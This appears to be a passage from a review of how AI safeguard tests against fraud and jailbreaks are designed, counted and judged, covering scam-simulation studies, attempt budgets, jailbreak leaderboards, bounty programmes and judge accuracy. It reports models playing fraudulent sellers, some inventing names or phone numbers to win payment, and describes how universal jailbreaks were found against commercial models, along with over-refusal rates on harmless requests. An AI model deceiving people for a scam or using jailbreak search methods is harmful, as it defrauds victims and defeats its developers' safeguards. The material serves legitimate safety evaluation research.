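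The effect also varied by crime. For identity theft, where many of the questions were technical, average actionability was 1.17 when the user stated the criminal purpose, close to complete refusal, and 1.89 when the user hid it. The difference was smaller for romance scams and CEO fraud, where models gave slightly more help even when the user admitted to planning a crime (1.46 and 1.62 respectively). Safeguards seem to have been better at detecting technical crime than manipulation, although all these scores are low.

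The choice of model had the largest influence on actionability. It made little difference whether the questions came from a lone amateur, a lone technical expert or an organised group. The simple jailbreaks that the team placed in the models' standing instructions had no clear effect.

These results are best read as evidence about low-effort misuse, because the questions were fixed in advance and not adapted when a model refused. The newest models in the study, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4, are no longer current. The test also includes no openly honest users, such as a bank employee preparing staff training, so it can't detect over-refusal.

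### Conversations between two models

In other studies, one model plays the fraudster and another plays the victim. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, produced 18,648 such dialogues in English and Chinese. The dialogues covered ten kinds of fraud described by China's Ministry of Public Security, including fake investments, false police officers and online romance. Each of eight models played both roles against every model in the group, including itself. Each dialogue had at most ten turns.

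| Outcome | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| The scam succeeded | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| The victim recognised the scam | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| No clear result | 29.6% | 41.3% |
| The dialogue broke down | about 28% | about 21% |

The researchers told the attacking model that it was simulating a scam for security research, so the prompt disclosed the behaviour to imitate but also stated a legitimate reason for it. A refusal could mean that the safeguards worked against a common excuse or that they blocked real research, and readers can't tell which from the dialogues alone.

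The success rates also don't measure how well safeguards work in general. Yuan and colleagues left out OpenAI's GPT models because these consistently refused at the first turn. They also excluded dialogues that broke down from closer analysis, although most of these had broken down because a safeguard intervened. Both exclusions make sense for studying how a scam develops, but they remove much of the evidence a safeguard tester would want.

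Pairing every model with every other shows separately how well each model deceives and how easily it is deceived. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest success rate of any attacker in English, 14.5%, but fell for only 1.5% of scams as the victim. Qwen-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, succeeded in 0.4% of its English attacks and fell for 16.5% of scams as the victim.

Yuan and colleagues used software to group the messages by topic, and two researchers sorted those topics into ten families of attack strategy and ten of defence. Attempts to move the victim to another channel appeared in over 80% of dialogues in both English and Chinese. Artificial urgency appeared in 78% of English dialogues and 51% of Chinese ones. Victims often resisted by delaying or by checking claims independently. The differences between languages suggest that an English-only test may miss some of a model's behaviour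 in other languages, although all the victims were models and people may well react differently.

### Agents that run the fraud

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested models in the role of the fraudster rather than an adviser. Ten models current in late 2026 played the seller in a common marketplace fraud, in which the seller offers something for free, collects a delivery fee in advance, and never delivers. Each model had 30 conversations with each of four kinds of buyer, from trusting to guarded, for a total of 1,200 conversations. No real people or payments were involved.

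The seller's instructions described the offer and payment terms without labelling the offer a scam or specifying whether the goods would arrive. An honest seller with strict terms could have given much the same instructions. Squire therefore scored what happened to the buyer's money as well as whether the model refused. The table gives results for six of the models, with 120 conversations each.

| Seller | Refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer left, or no result |
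|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 | 0 |
| Muse Spark Open | 55 | 58 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 | 29 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 99 | 4 | 4 |
| All ten models (1,200) | 196 | 737 | 188 | 79 |

Claude Opus 5.5 stopped the fraud in 6% of conversations if only refusals and warnings count. But the buyer kept the money in 79%, mostly because Opus changed the terms to make payment due on delivery. Neither Sonnet nor GPT ever refused, and their more detailed outcomes differ only slightly. Grok's perfect record is harder to judge because the test had no clearly honest seller for it to help.

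When the seller took part, the three more trusting kinds of buyer paid in 87% to 92% of conversations, but the guarded buyer paid in 21%. Some sellers persuaded guarded buyers by inventing a name or phone number. This is better evidence of dishonesty than accepting the delivery fee, because an honest seller would have no reason to make up an identity.

Squire also searched the models' written reasoning and messages for signs that the seller had recognised a possible scam, and found them in 472 conversations. The buyer paid in 133 of these. In some, the model reasoned that it would deliver the furniture, although it had no furniture and no way to deliver any. Squire concludes that such models assessed their own honesty when they should have considered the buyer's risk. That seems a fair reading of the examples, but GPT's reasoning was unavailable, and an automatic search can miss recognition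 or find it where there was none.

The same model played both seller and buyer, so a high payment rate may reflect a persuasive seller or a gullible buyer. Mixing the pairs, as Yuan and colleagues do, would help distinguish the two. Squire proposes using one fixed model as the buyer in future tests. The buyers also knew that they were in a simulation.

How openly testers describe the crime also affects whether they measure willingness or skill. MakeMePay, an older OpenAI test that Squire discusses, tells one model that it is a successful con artist and scores it on how often and how much another model pays. A low score could mean that the model was unconvincing or that it refused the role. Squire's plain instructions come closer to showing what a model will do for an ordinary customer.

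Results can differ widely between types of fraud. According to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), a December preprint by John Francis, Jonathan Bright and John D. Gallacher tested 19 models in 190 simulated romance scams. In 21 runs, the agent sent an email asking for a bank transfer and included payment details. All 21 involved open-source models, whereas closed models such as GPT and Claude Sonnet collected the delivery charge in most of Squire's conversations. Part of the difference may be that a delivery charge looks more like normal business than a request for money after a fake courtship. The preprint and Squire's study also used different measures, since the preprint counted requests for payment and Squire counted payments.

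### What developers' rules cover

Testers can compare a model's answers to requests for malicious code with Anthropic's four categories of cyber use. The categories describe classifiers that don't cover scams without a cyber element, so they provide no comparable grading for fraud. Anthropic also excludes general financial crime and the theft of cryptocurrency wallets. It considers some of the excluded topics harmless but doesn't say which.

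Requests for a phishing email can fall under different rules depending on whether the email would deliver malware or only persuade someone to send money. Staff training is a third case, since it often uses imitation phishing emails, and Anthropic lists security awareness training as a benign use that the classifiers should allow. All three emails could have nearly the same wording and differ only in an attachment or link, so testers need to record the intended use along with the request.

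Anthropic treats fraud as misuse even though the cyber classifiers don't cover it. It reported the dating-app operation as misuse, just as OpenAI reported the scam network that used ChatGPT. Heiding and Lermen consider such voluntary efforts inconsistent between companies, and suggest that governments legally require companies to monitor and disrupt misuse. Account-level enforcement may suit fraud better than refusals do, since a pattern across many conversations can reveal a purpose that no single message shows. A test that scores only the model's answers will not measure how well that enforcement works.

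## Repeated probing and how success rates are counted

A criminal who gets a refusal can ask again, so a test that stops at the first refusal will usually make safeguards look stronger than they are. The longer testers keep revising and retrying, the more often they tend to succeed. An attack success rate is therefore close to meaningless without the attempt budget, which is the number of queries, hours or dollars a tester may use on a request before recording a failure.

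### What a study has to fix and record

Some red-teaming aims only to show that a failure is possible, and one good example is enough for that. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) accept such work but criticize published success rates, which readers use to decide that one model is safer than another. Repeated probing can support that comparison only if it follows a protocol that another team could repeat.

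In July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI launched a leaderboard comparing how well models from four developers resist jailbreaks, described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The tests drew on the same 360 harmful requests for every model, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The cyber requests include ones about malware and stolen login details, but there is no fraud domain.

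A study also has to state who or what revises the requests, because a program can repeat its search exactly, while a person draws on experience that is hard to write down. Timm and colleagues tested 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques, of which a program picked 1,000 at random and one experienced red-teamer specified 500. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain. On Grok 4.5, from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), 63 of the random combinations passed (6.3%), compared with 385 of the expert's (77%). On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 (1.8%) and 231 (46%). Another expert might have done better or worse, but the gaps are so large that a figure like "1,000 attempts" is hard to interpret without knowing who or what chose them.

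This was a static test because the testers fixed all 1,500 combinations in advance. In an adaptive test, a person or program uses each response to choose the next attempt. Timm and colleagues left adaptive searches for later because running one for every combination and request would have cost too much.

Studies also need to define what counts as an attempt. A tester who sends twelve messages in one conversation could report one attempt or twelve. Either convention works if the study states it, and recording the number of both conversations and messages lets readers convert between them.

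Many testers stop as soon as they succeed, which is sensible for finding flaws but can badly distort a success rate. Suppose every attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each tester stops at the first success and reports one divided by the number of attempts. The average of those reports would be about 8%, four times the true rate, because testers who succeed early report very high figures. Dividing everyone's total successes by their total attempts gives about 2%. Testers who stop when they run out of ideas cause a different problem, since the hardest requests may then get the fewest attempts.

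Testers should record the versions of both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update dated August 6, describes two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in service at once. ChatGPT users got the August version, while ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex kept the July one, so a report of a jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol in August could refer to either. Settings also matter. Timm and colleagues list the week of testing and the amount of reasoning for each model, and note that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.

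It also helps to log whether the model refused or a separate system blocked the request. When Timm and colleagues sent their cyber requests without any jailbreak, Anthropic's systems blocked all of them before Claude Fable 5 began to answer. Nothing blocked the same requests to Gemini or Grok at that stage, so any refusal had to come from the models themselves. Such blocks can also vary between identical runs, so one refusal doesn't establish that a system always refuses.

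Finally, a study needs requests that play no part in the search, because testers who try many approaches on a few requests will find some that work by luck. Timm and colleagues first tried all 1,500 combinations on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least four. A combination with a true success rate of 20% has a 5.6% chance of passing that screen, so if all 1,500 were that weak, about 84 would still pass. The second screen used 24 new requests per domain and again required success on at least half, which a combination with a true rate of 20% has only about a one in a thousand chance of achieving. They then tested the survivors on the domain's full 72 requests, with the 75% threshold. The earlier screens had already used 32 of those 72, so this last test was not fully independent, but the high threshold makes passing by luck unlikely.

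All of this should be recorded in a log of individual attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that without such a log, a badly counted success rate often can't be corrected afterwards, so they had to run new experiments.

### How the attempt budget drives the result

If each attempt at a request has a 2% chance of success, a tester who allows one attempt per request would report a success rate of 2%. If the tester allows 50 attempts and they are independent, so that one outcome doesn't affect the next, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, and the chance of at least one success is about 64%. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

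The average chance of success per attempt is not enough to predict how many requests will succeed after repeated attempts, because the chance varies between requests. If half the requests have a 4% chance and the other half have none, the average is still 2%, but 50 attempts per request succeed on only about 44% of the requests. More attempts cannot raise that rate above 50%. The table compares three imaginary models.

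| Attempts per request | Model A: 2% on every request | Model B: 4% on half, 0% on the rest | Model C: 10% on half, 0% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% | 33% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% | 50% |
| 200 | 98% | 50% | 50% |

Model C looks the least safe with ten attempts, but model A does with 50. The number of attempts allowed can therefore change how models rank as well as their success rates, so a study that reports success at several attempt limits is much more informative than one that reports it at only one.

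Chouldechova and colleagues observed the effect on Meta's older Llama 2 models. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts under each of 49 settings, some of which made the model's output more random. With one attempt per prompt, the success rate stayed near 20%, except at the most random settings. When they counted a prompt as a success if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the rate rose as the output became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many prompts but raised it for others from almost zero to slightly above zero. With 49 attempts, many of these prompts succeeded at least once.

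Simply repeating a request is much less effective against current commercial systems. Timm and colleagues sent each of their 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak and counted a request as successful if any of the ten responses was harmful. Grok 4.5 produced harmful responses to 15 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none. If every request had even a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, about 34 of the 360 should have succeeded.

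### When attempts build on each other

The formula stops being accurate once testers learn from refusals. A tester who works out what the safeguards respond to will have a better chance on the fortieth attempt than on the first. A tester who is stuck on a bad idea may have no chance on any attempt, and a tester's chance may fall once the developer has flagged their account. Trying fifty variations on one idea is also a much narrower search than trying fifty different ideas. Timm and colleagues adjust one of their cost estimates for this, so that ten jailbreaks built from nearly the same techniques count as little more than one.

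In an adaptive test, it makes more sense to treat a whole run as the unit of analysis, where a run is one tester, or one fresh start of a program, with a fixed budget. Suppose 20 people work separately for five hours each and six of them find a jailbreak. The team can report that 30% succeeded within five hours. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 15% to 52%, because the sample size is 20 even if those people sent thousands of messages. If the testers share notes, the effective sample is smaller.

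Developers also run adaptive tests with automated attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one in which attackers probe and escalate over a conversation, and the score is the model's worst-case rate of resisting them. OpenAI expects more variance at high attacker budgets, because both the model and the grader then have to hold up in every scenario. A single weakness or grading error can decide the outcome. The test also leaves out the classifiers and other protections around the deployed model, so the score doesn't estimate what a customer could obtain.

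### Comparing rates across studies

Chouldechova and colleagues compare red-teaming to a medical trial. It would be a mistake to call a new drug better because its two-year survival rate is higher than the old drug's three-year rate. They argue that published comparisons of jailbreaks make this kind of mistake fairly often.

Their main example is a study by Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an established rival. The researchers generated one final response per prompt for the rival, but generated 392 for their own method and had a scoring model choose the best. Even a prompt with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. The new method may still be better, but this comparison doesn't establish that. A fairer comparison would have given the rival 392 attempts as well.

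In a second example, a large study by Chu and colleagues gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per prompt but tried the unaltered prompts only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered prompt 50 times to one of the same models, Llama 2 7B, at a very random setting. They succeeded on 83% of the prompts, close to the 88% that the study had reported for its best method, though the two figures come from different judges. The 83% also includes answers that no developer would want to block, because many of the prompts were harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Still, the proposal that anyone who reports the best of 50 attempts with a jailbreak should also report the best of 50 without it seems right and is easy to follow.

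Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of two success rates. Conceptual coherence requires both rates to estimate the same kind of quantity, such as success within 50 attempts by an attacker with the same knowledge. Measurement validity requires that the requests are really harmful and that the judge recognises success equally well for every system. Measures can differ even within one document. For prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions that override those the model should follow, OpenAI reports one result as the share of attempts that succeed, but its jailbreak test uses the worst case. The first figure can be low even when the second shows a serious weakness.

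Applied strictly, these conditions would rule out most comparisons between separate studies, but not comparisons within one study. FAR.AI's ranking is more trustworthy than one assembled from several papers because all the models faced the same combinations and requests under the same scoring. However, the tests took place in two separate weeks, and a fixed set of attacks may happen to work better on some models than others.

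### Budgets in hours, attempts and money

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a bounty programme in which red-teamers tried to get past one of Anthropic's defences and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to answer all eight with at least half the detail that an undefended model would give. Nobody found one in an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts. After 30 hours, one participant did find what the researchers call a high-risk vulnerability, which answers more than five of the eight questions.

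Testing hours are hard to count. Anthropic estimated them from usage logs divided into five-minute blocks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, which covers an earlier version of the defence, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) checked such estimates against the hours testers reported. They arrived at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and warned that relying on self-reports may have made the estimate too high. A total also doesn't show how the time was divided among testers. A hundred people who each spend 17 hours may all try the same obvious ideas, while one person who spends 1,700 hours would probably move on to others.

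Attempts are easier to count, and Cunningham and colleagues use them to compare four generations of the defence.

| Defence | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Newest version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

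The newest defence has the lowest rate and may well be the strongest, but these counts don't establish that. Its rate rests on a single discovery. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. That calculation treats attempts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The bounties and questions also changed between some of the tests.

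The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) mostly reports how long a jailbreak takes to find. Its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 took six hours. According to the news site The Decoder, it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agent tasks. Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that some models took ten minutes to jailbreak at the start of a six-month period and seven hours at the end. This is probably the 40-fold difference in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Davies also gave times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

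The roughly 300-fold gap between six hours and 1,736 hours doesn't measure how much easier GPT-5.5 was to break than Anthropic's system, because AISI's specialists worked on cyber requests and the bounty participants on weapons questions. Six hours is also the time one team needed to succeed, while 1,736 hours is the combined time of people who didn't.

In FAR.AI's report, Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and give a lower limit of $14,200 on the cost.

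They also estimate the cost for an attacker who wants just one jailbreak. It is roughly the price of an attempt multiplied by the number of attempts each candidate needs and the number of candidates the attacker tries before one works. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the survivors on 103. The attacker needs 103 requests to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the weaker one and an 80% chance of recognising the stronger one.

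The estimated cost depends heavily on these assumptions. In the cyber domain, it is $206 for Grok and $581 for Gemini, but it rises to $954 and about $6,200 if the attacker skips the quick screen. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar estimates.

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a much lower price of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain. This is probably total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, without the adjustments in the other estimate. The post also says the $58 jailbreak drew harmful information from every domain tested. The technical report doesn't support that, since it counts jailbreaks that are universal in any one domain and reports none for Grok 4.5 in biology. All the prices apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit,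 and none measures the cost of getting a single piece of malware, which doesn't require a universal jailbreak.

### What zero successes can show

When independent attempts all fail, the rule of three puts the chance of success per attempt below about three divided by the number of attempts, with 95% confidence. After 50 failures, the chance could still be as high as about 6%. At that rate, a second tester would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 50 attempts. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

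FAR.AI's random search tried 1,000 combinations and found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or Sol. This rule puts their share of the pool below about 0.3%. But the pool contains more than 100 million valid combinations, so it could still include as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The expert's 500 combinations also failed, which makes a number that high less likely.

Timm and colleagues use the same rule to calculate the $14,200 lower limit. They interpret it to mean, with 95% confidence, that an attacker would have to spend at least that much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. Strictly, the limit applies to the average cost of searching this pool at random, so a lucky attacker could spend less. Grok and Gemini have the same $14,200 limit in biology, where the search also found none, so the figure mainly reflects how much searching FAR.AI did and is not an estimate of what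 it would cost to break Fable 5.

The rule of three does not apply to attackers who search differently from those tested, and such attackers have repeatedly succeeded where others failed. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage version of its classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

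AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but FAR.AI found none in the week of June 29. The Decoder reports that OpenAI updated the safeguards after AISI's test, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from confirming that the final version worked. FAR.AI may have found no universal jailbreak because the safeguards had improved, or because its fixed set of attacks missed one that AISI's specialists could find.

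GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case. FAR.AI tested it in the week of July 13 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain. On August 3, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reported in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak had got the same model to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI and co-wrote the leaderboard, so the report did not come from a rival. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before Sol's launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI had also used over 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

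These findings don't contradict FAR.AI's. FAR.AI's testers sent prepared messages and scored the replies, while the jailbreaks that AISI found kept working through long tasks with tools. In its launch post, FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Its result shows that none of the 1,500 fixed combinations of known techniques tested in the week of July 13, 2026, was a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't rule out narrower failures. In the same study, Sol gave a harmful answer to one cyber request that the testers had simply sent ten times.

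## Judging whether a response counts as a success

An attack success rate is the share of responses that a judge marks as successful attacks. Two judges can produce very different rates from the same responses, either because they apply different standards or because one makes more mistakes.

### Four standards

The loosest standard counts any response that isn't a refusal as a success. A stricter standard also requires the response to address the request, and a still stricter one requires it to be correct and specific enough to use. The strictest counts only responses that would work. If someone asks for ransomware, an essay on the history of encryption meets only the loosest standard, while a vague outline of how ransomware operates also addresses the request. A program that looks complete may seem correct and specific, but it meets the strictest standard only if it locks files.

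A model that doesn't refuse a request may still give little useful help. *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced MalwareBench, recorded whether each model refused and then rated its answers from 1 (incoherent or irrelevant) to 4 (well-developed code that does what the user asked). With GPT-4o as the judge, the very small CodeGen-Multi and Alibaba's Qwen-Turbo each refused about 43% of the jailbreak prompts. Excluding refusals, however, CodeGen-Multi's answers averaged about 1.1 and Qwen-Turbo's about 2.7. The refusal rate alone would not show that most of CodeGen-Multi's answers were useless.

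In *Breaking the Code*, Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied four successive tests to the output of coding agents on JAWS-Bench. The agents worked in an empty workspace, on a single unfinished file, or on an unfinished project with many files. The table gives averages as a share of all requests, for seven models in the empty workspace and six in the other two settings.

| Standard | Empty workspace | Single file | Many files |
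|---|---|---|---|
| The agent complied | 60.5% | 77.7% | 84.0% |
| The output was also harmful | 57.8% | 71.2% | 74.1% |
| The code also had no syntax errors | 52.3% | 26.0% | 59.9% |
| The code also ran without errors | 27.2% | 4.3% | 31.3% |

For the empty workspace, the same responses could give a reported success rate of 61% or 27%, depending on the standard used. The choice of standard can also change which model looks safer. In the projects with many files, Llama 3.1 70B complied more often than OpenAI's o1 (85% against 65%) but produced harmful output less often (45% against 61%). Llama's code ran slightly more often (20% against 17%).

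### Running code, and why fraud text has no equivalent

Running a program gives stronger evidence that it works than reading it does. Code that looks finished can still call a function that doesn't exist or depend on a missing file, and a reader may easily overlook either. Saha and colleagues ran the code in a container, a sealed-off environment, and counted it as working if it finished with exit code 0, the usual signal that a program ended without an error. They checked 50 of these verdicts by hand and found no mistakes.

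However, a program that does nothing can finish with exit code 0. Other programs may fail in the container but work elsewhere, perhaps because they need a network connection or a particular type of computer. A program designed to run until someone stops it might never finish. The 27% in the table could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of working malware. The 4.3% for single files is also partly due to editing errors, because the agent failed to make an edit at least once in about half of those runs.

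A better check would test for the intended effect. According to Young and Moody, RedCode does this for part of its collection, using scripts that verify whether a risky operation took place inside a container. For the harmful programs that models write, it relies on VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. A scanner can recognise code that resembles known malware, but a match doesn't show that the code works.

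Testers can also run a phishing page, as Ji and colleagues did with made-up login details. They can't test a scam email or phone script this way, because it works only if a particular person believes it. A judge can check whether the message has a plausible story and a request for payment, but a message with both may still convince no one. Judging fraud text alone can therefore show only whether it is correct and specific, and finding out whether it works requires an experiment with people.

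### From keywords to rubrics

The simplest judge is a program that looks for stock refusal phrases and counts a response as a success if it finds none. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, give the example of a request for an advertisement encouraging children to eat laundry detergent. The model warned parents about the danger instead, but its warning contained no stock phrase, so the program recorded a successful jailbreak. The same method misjudged every incoherent response in a set that people had already labelled. It can also count a success as a failure when a model apologises and then answers anyway.

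Three projects in 2024 tried to improve on this. StrongREJECT, by Souly and colleagues, had a language model score each response from 0 to 1, using a written rubric that covers whether the response refused and how specific and convincing it was. A jailbreak that produces only vague text therefore scores low. HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, came with a language model trained as a judge, which counts a response as a success only if it substantially carries out the request. JailbreakBench, by Chao and colleagues, included 300 examples with human judgments for checking automatic judges.

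These checks use human labels as the reference, but those labels depend on the instructions raters receive. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers and paid raters labelled 6,642 responses on a five-point scale from refusal to full compliance. The paid raters first had to pass a ten-question quiz, and a review of 90 labels found 95% agreement on whether the response was harmful. The instructions told raters to assess the model's willingness to comply, so malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful. Even a judge that matched these labels perfectly would therefore not measure whether code works.

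### How accurate language models are as judges

Li and colleagues had three language models judge the same responses to jailbreak prompts. The average refusal rate was 45% according to GPT-4o, 63% according to GPT-4o-mini and 41% according to Llama 3.3. The judges' errors on 300 responses labelled by three experts help explain the gap. GPT-4o-mini mistook answers for refusals in 24.7% of the 300 and refusals for answers in 1.3%. Llama mistook answers for refusals in 3.0% and refusals for answers in 10.0%. If each judge's net error was the same in the full set, the corrected rates would be about 41% for GPT-4o, 40% for GPT-4o-mini and 48% for Llama, which would remove most of the disagreement.

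GPT-4o agreed with the experts less often on finer judgments. They agreed on whether a response was a refusal in 90% of cases, on whether its quality was in the upper or lower half of the scale in 80%, and on its exact score in 68%.

Davis and colleagues found an even wider range with three small judges. The reported success rate of one jailbreak method was 6% with one judge and 88% with another. The researchers reran the attack with each judge, and the judge's scores could affect the search, so the two figures describe different sets of responses. Much larger judges might also agree more closely.

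Published results on judges' accuracy appear to conflict. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four specialised safety judges, including HarmBench's classifier and Meta's Llama Guard 3, on equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and on average they did only slightly better than guessing. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested 37 general-purpose models, and the best, GPT-4o, reached an F1 score of 0.96. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines precision (the share of flagged responses that are really harmful) with recall (the share of harmful responses that the judge flags).

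The two results are probably compatible. The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* cover only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals and left the hard cases. Biskupski and Kleber used a more ordinary mix of 534 items, though a single person labelled them all and only 34 involved jailbreaks. The studies also used different judges, although both included Llama Guard 3, which Biskupski and Kleber found less accurate on average than a general-purpose model of similar size. A judge's published accuracy therefore only weakly predicts its accuracy on a new set of jailbreak responses, and testers should have people label a sample of their own responses.

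Asking a judge model for a second verdict is a poor way to catch its mistakes. In Biskupski and Kleber's tests, the judges that had passed earlier rounds gave the same verdict at least 95.5% of the time over five runs, so a mistaken judge would usually repeat its mistake. Having a model review its own verdict made nearly all results slightly worse. Some models couldn't serve as judges because content filters blocked the material they had to assess.

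#### Errors that favour one system or attack

Even a fairly accurate judge can make one system look safer than another that is equally harmful. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both produce harmful responses half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses. Suppose that for system A, the judge catches 76% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones. Because half the responses are harmful, the reported rate of harmful responses is the average of the two, or 46%. If for system B the judge catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, the reported rate is 60%, and the 14-point difference is due entirely to the judge's errors.

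Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. They recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each system and each jailbreak method.

False alarms also build up over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses has about a 64% chance of flagging at least one of 50 such responses. If the tester allows 50 attempts per request and stops at the first flagged response, a model that never gave harmful help could appear to fail on nearly two thirds of requests. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that sampled the most responses had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. They suggest collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping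 at the first.

#### Working backwards from the response

Davis and colleagues propose judging a response by whether the original request can be reconstructed from it, rather than by asking directly whether it is harmful. A language model is given only the response and writes the request it seems to answer. The method then generates five decoys, which resemble the original request but are for something different. In each of five comparisons, a model is given the original request, the reconstruction and one decoy, and picks the one that is a request for the same thing as the original, or neither. The response counts as a success if the reconstruction is picked at least three times.

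A refusal contains almost nothing from which the model can reconstruct the user's request, so this method rarely mistakes one for a success. On the human-labelled StrongREJECT responses, its average error was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.34 for the same small models using StrongREJECT's rubric. However, its average error was 0.43 on responses that did answer the request, because many didn't reveal enough about what the user had asked. The method is better suited to checking that a reported success is real than to certifying that a model is safe, and Davis and colleagues warn against relying on it alone to certify safety.

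### FORTRESS and its paired requests

A separate rubric for each request narrows the judge's task. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) has one for each of its 500 harmful requests about weapons, political violence and crime, including 67 about fraud and 30 about privacy and scams. It leaves out offensive hacking, partly because the researchers found it hard to set objective thresholds for automatic scoring.

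Experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each request. For a fraud request, one might ask whether the response supplies a message that is ready to send. Three models (OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answer every question, and the majority answer counts. If the majority answers yes to three of six questions, the response scores 50. The average over all 500 requests is the tested model's risk score.

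Each harmful request also has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic, often a request for historical or educational information. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless requests that the tested model declines. A single smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, judges the responses to these requests, with 95.5% accuracy against human labels.

| Model | Risk score (0 to 100) | Harmless requests refused |
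|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8% |
| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.6% |

Newer models have replaced all four, but the table shows why the pairs are useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best risk score, but it refused about four times as many harmless requests as o1, whose risk score was only slightly worse.

The risk score is harder to interpret than a success rate. A score of 50 could mean that half the responses were fully harmful and the rest harmless, or that every response met half its criteria. The score also weights every question in a rubric equally, although one missing detail may make a response useless. For fraud, even a perfect score would mean only that the text contains what the experts were looking for.

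### Panels of judges

A panel of judge models can cancel out one model's peculiarities, especially if the models come from different companies. If three judges were each right 90% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 97% of the time, and with five judges this would rise to about 99%.

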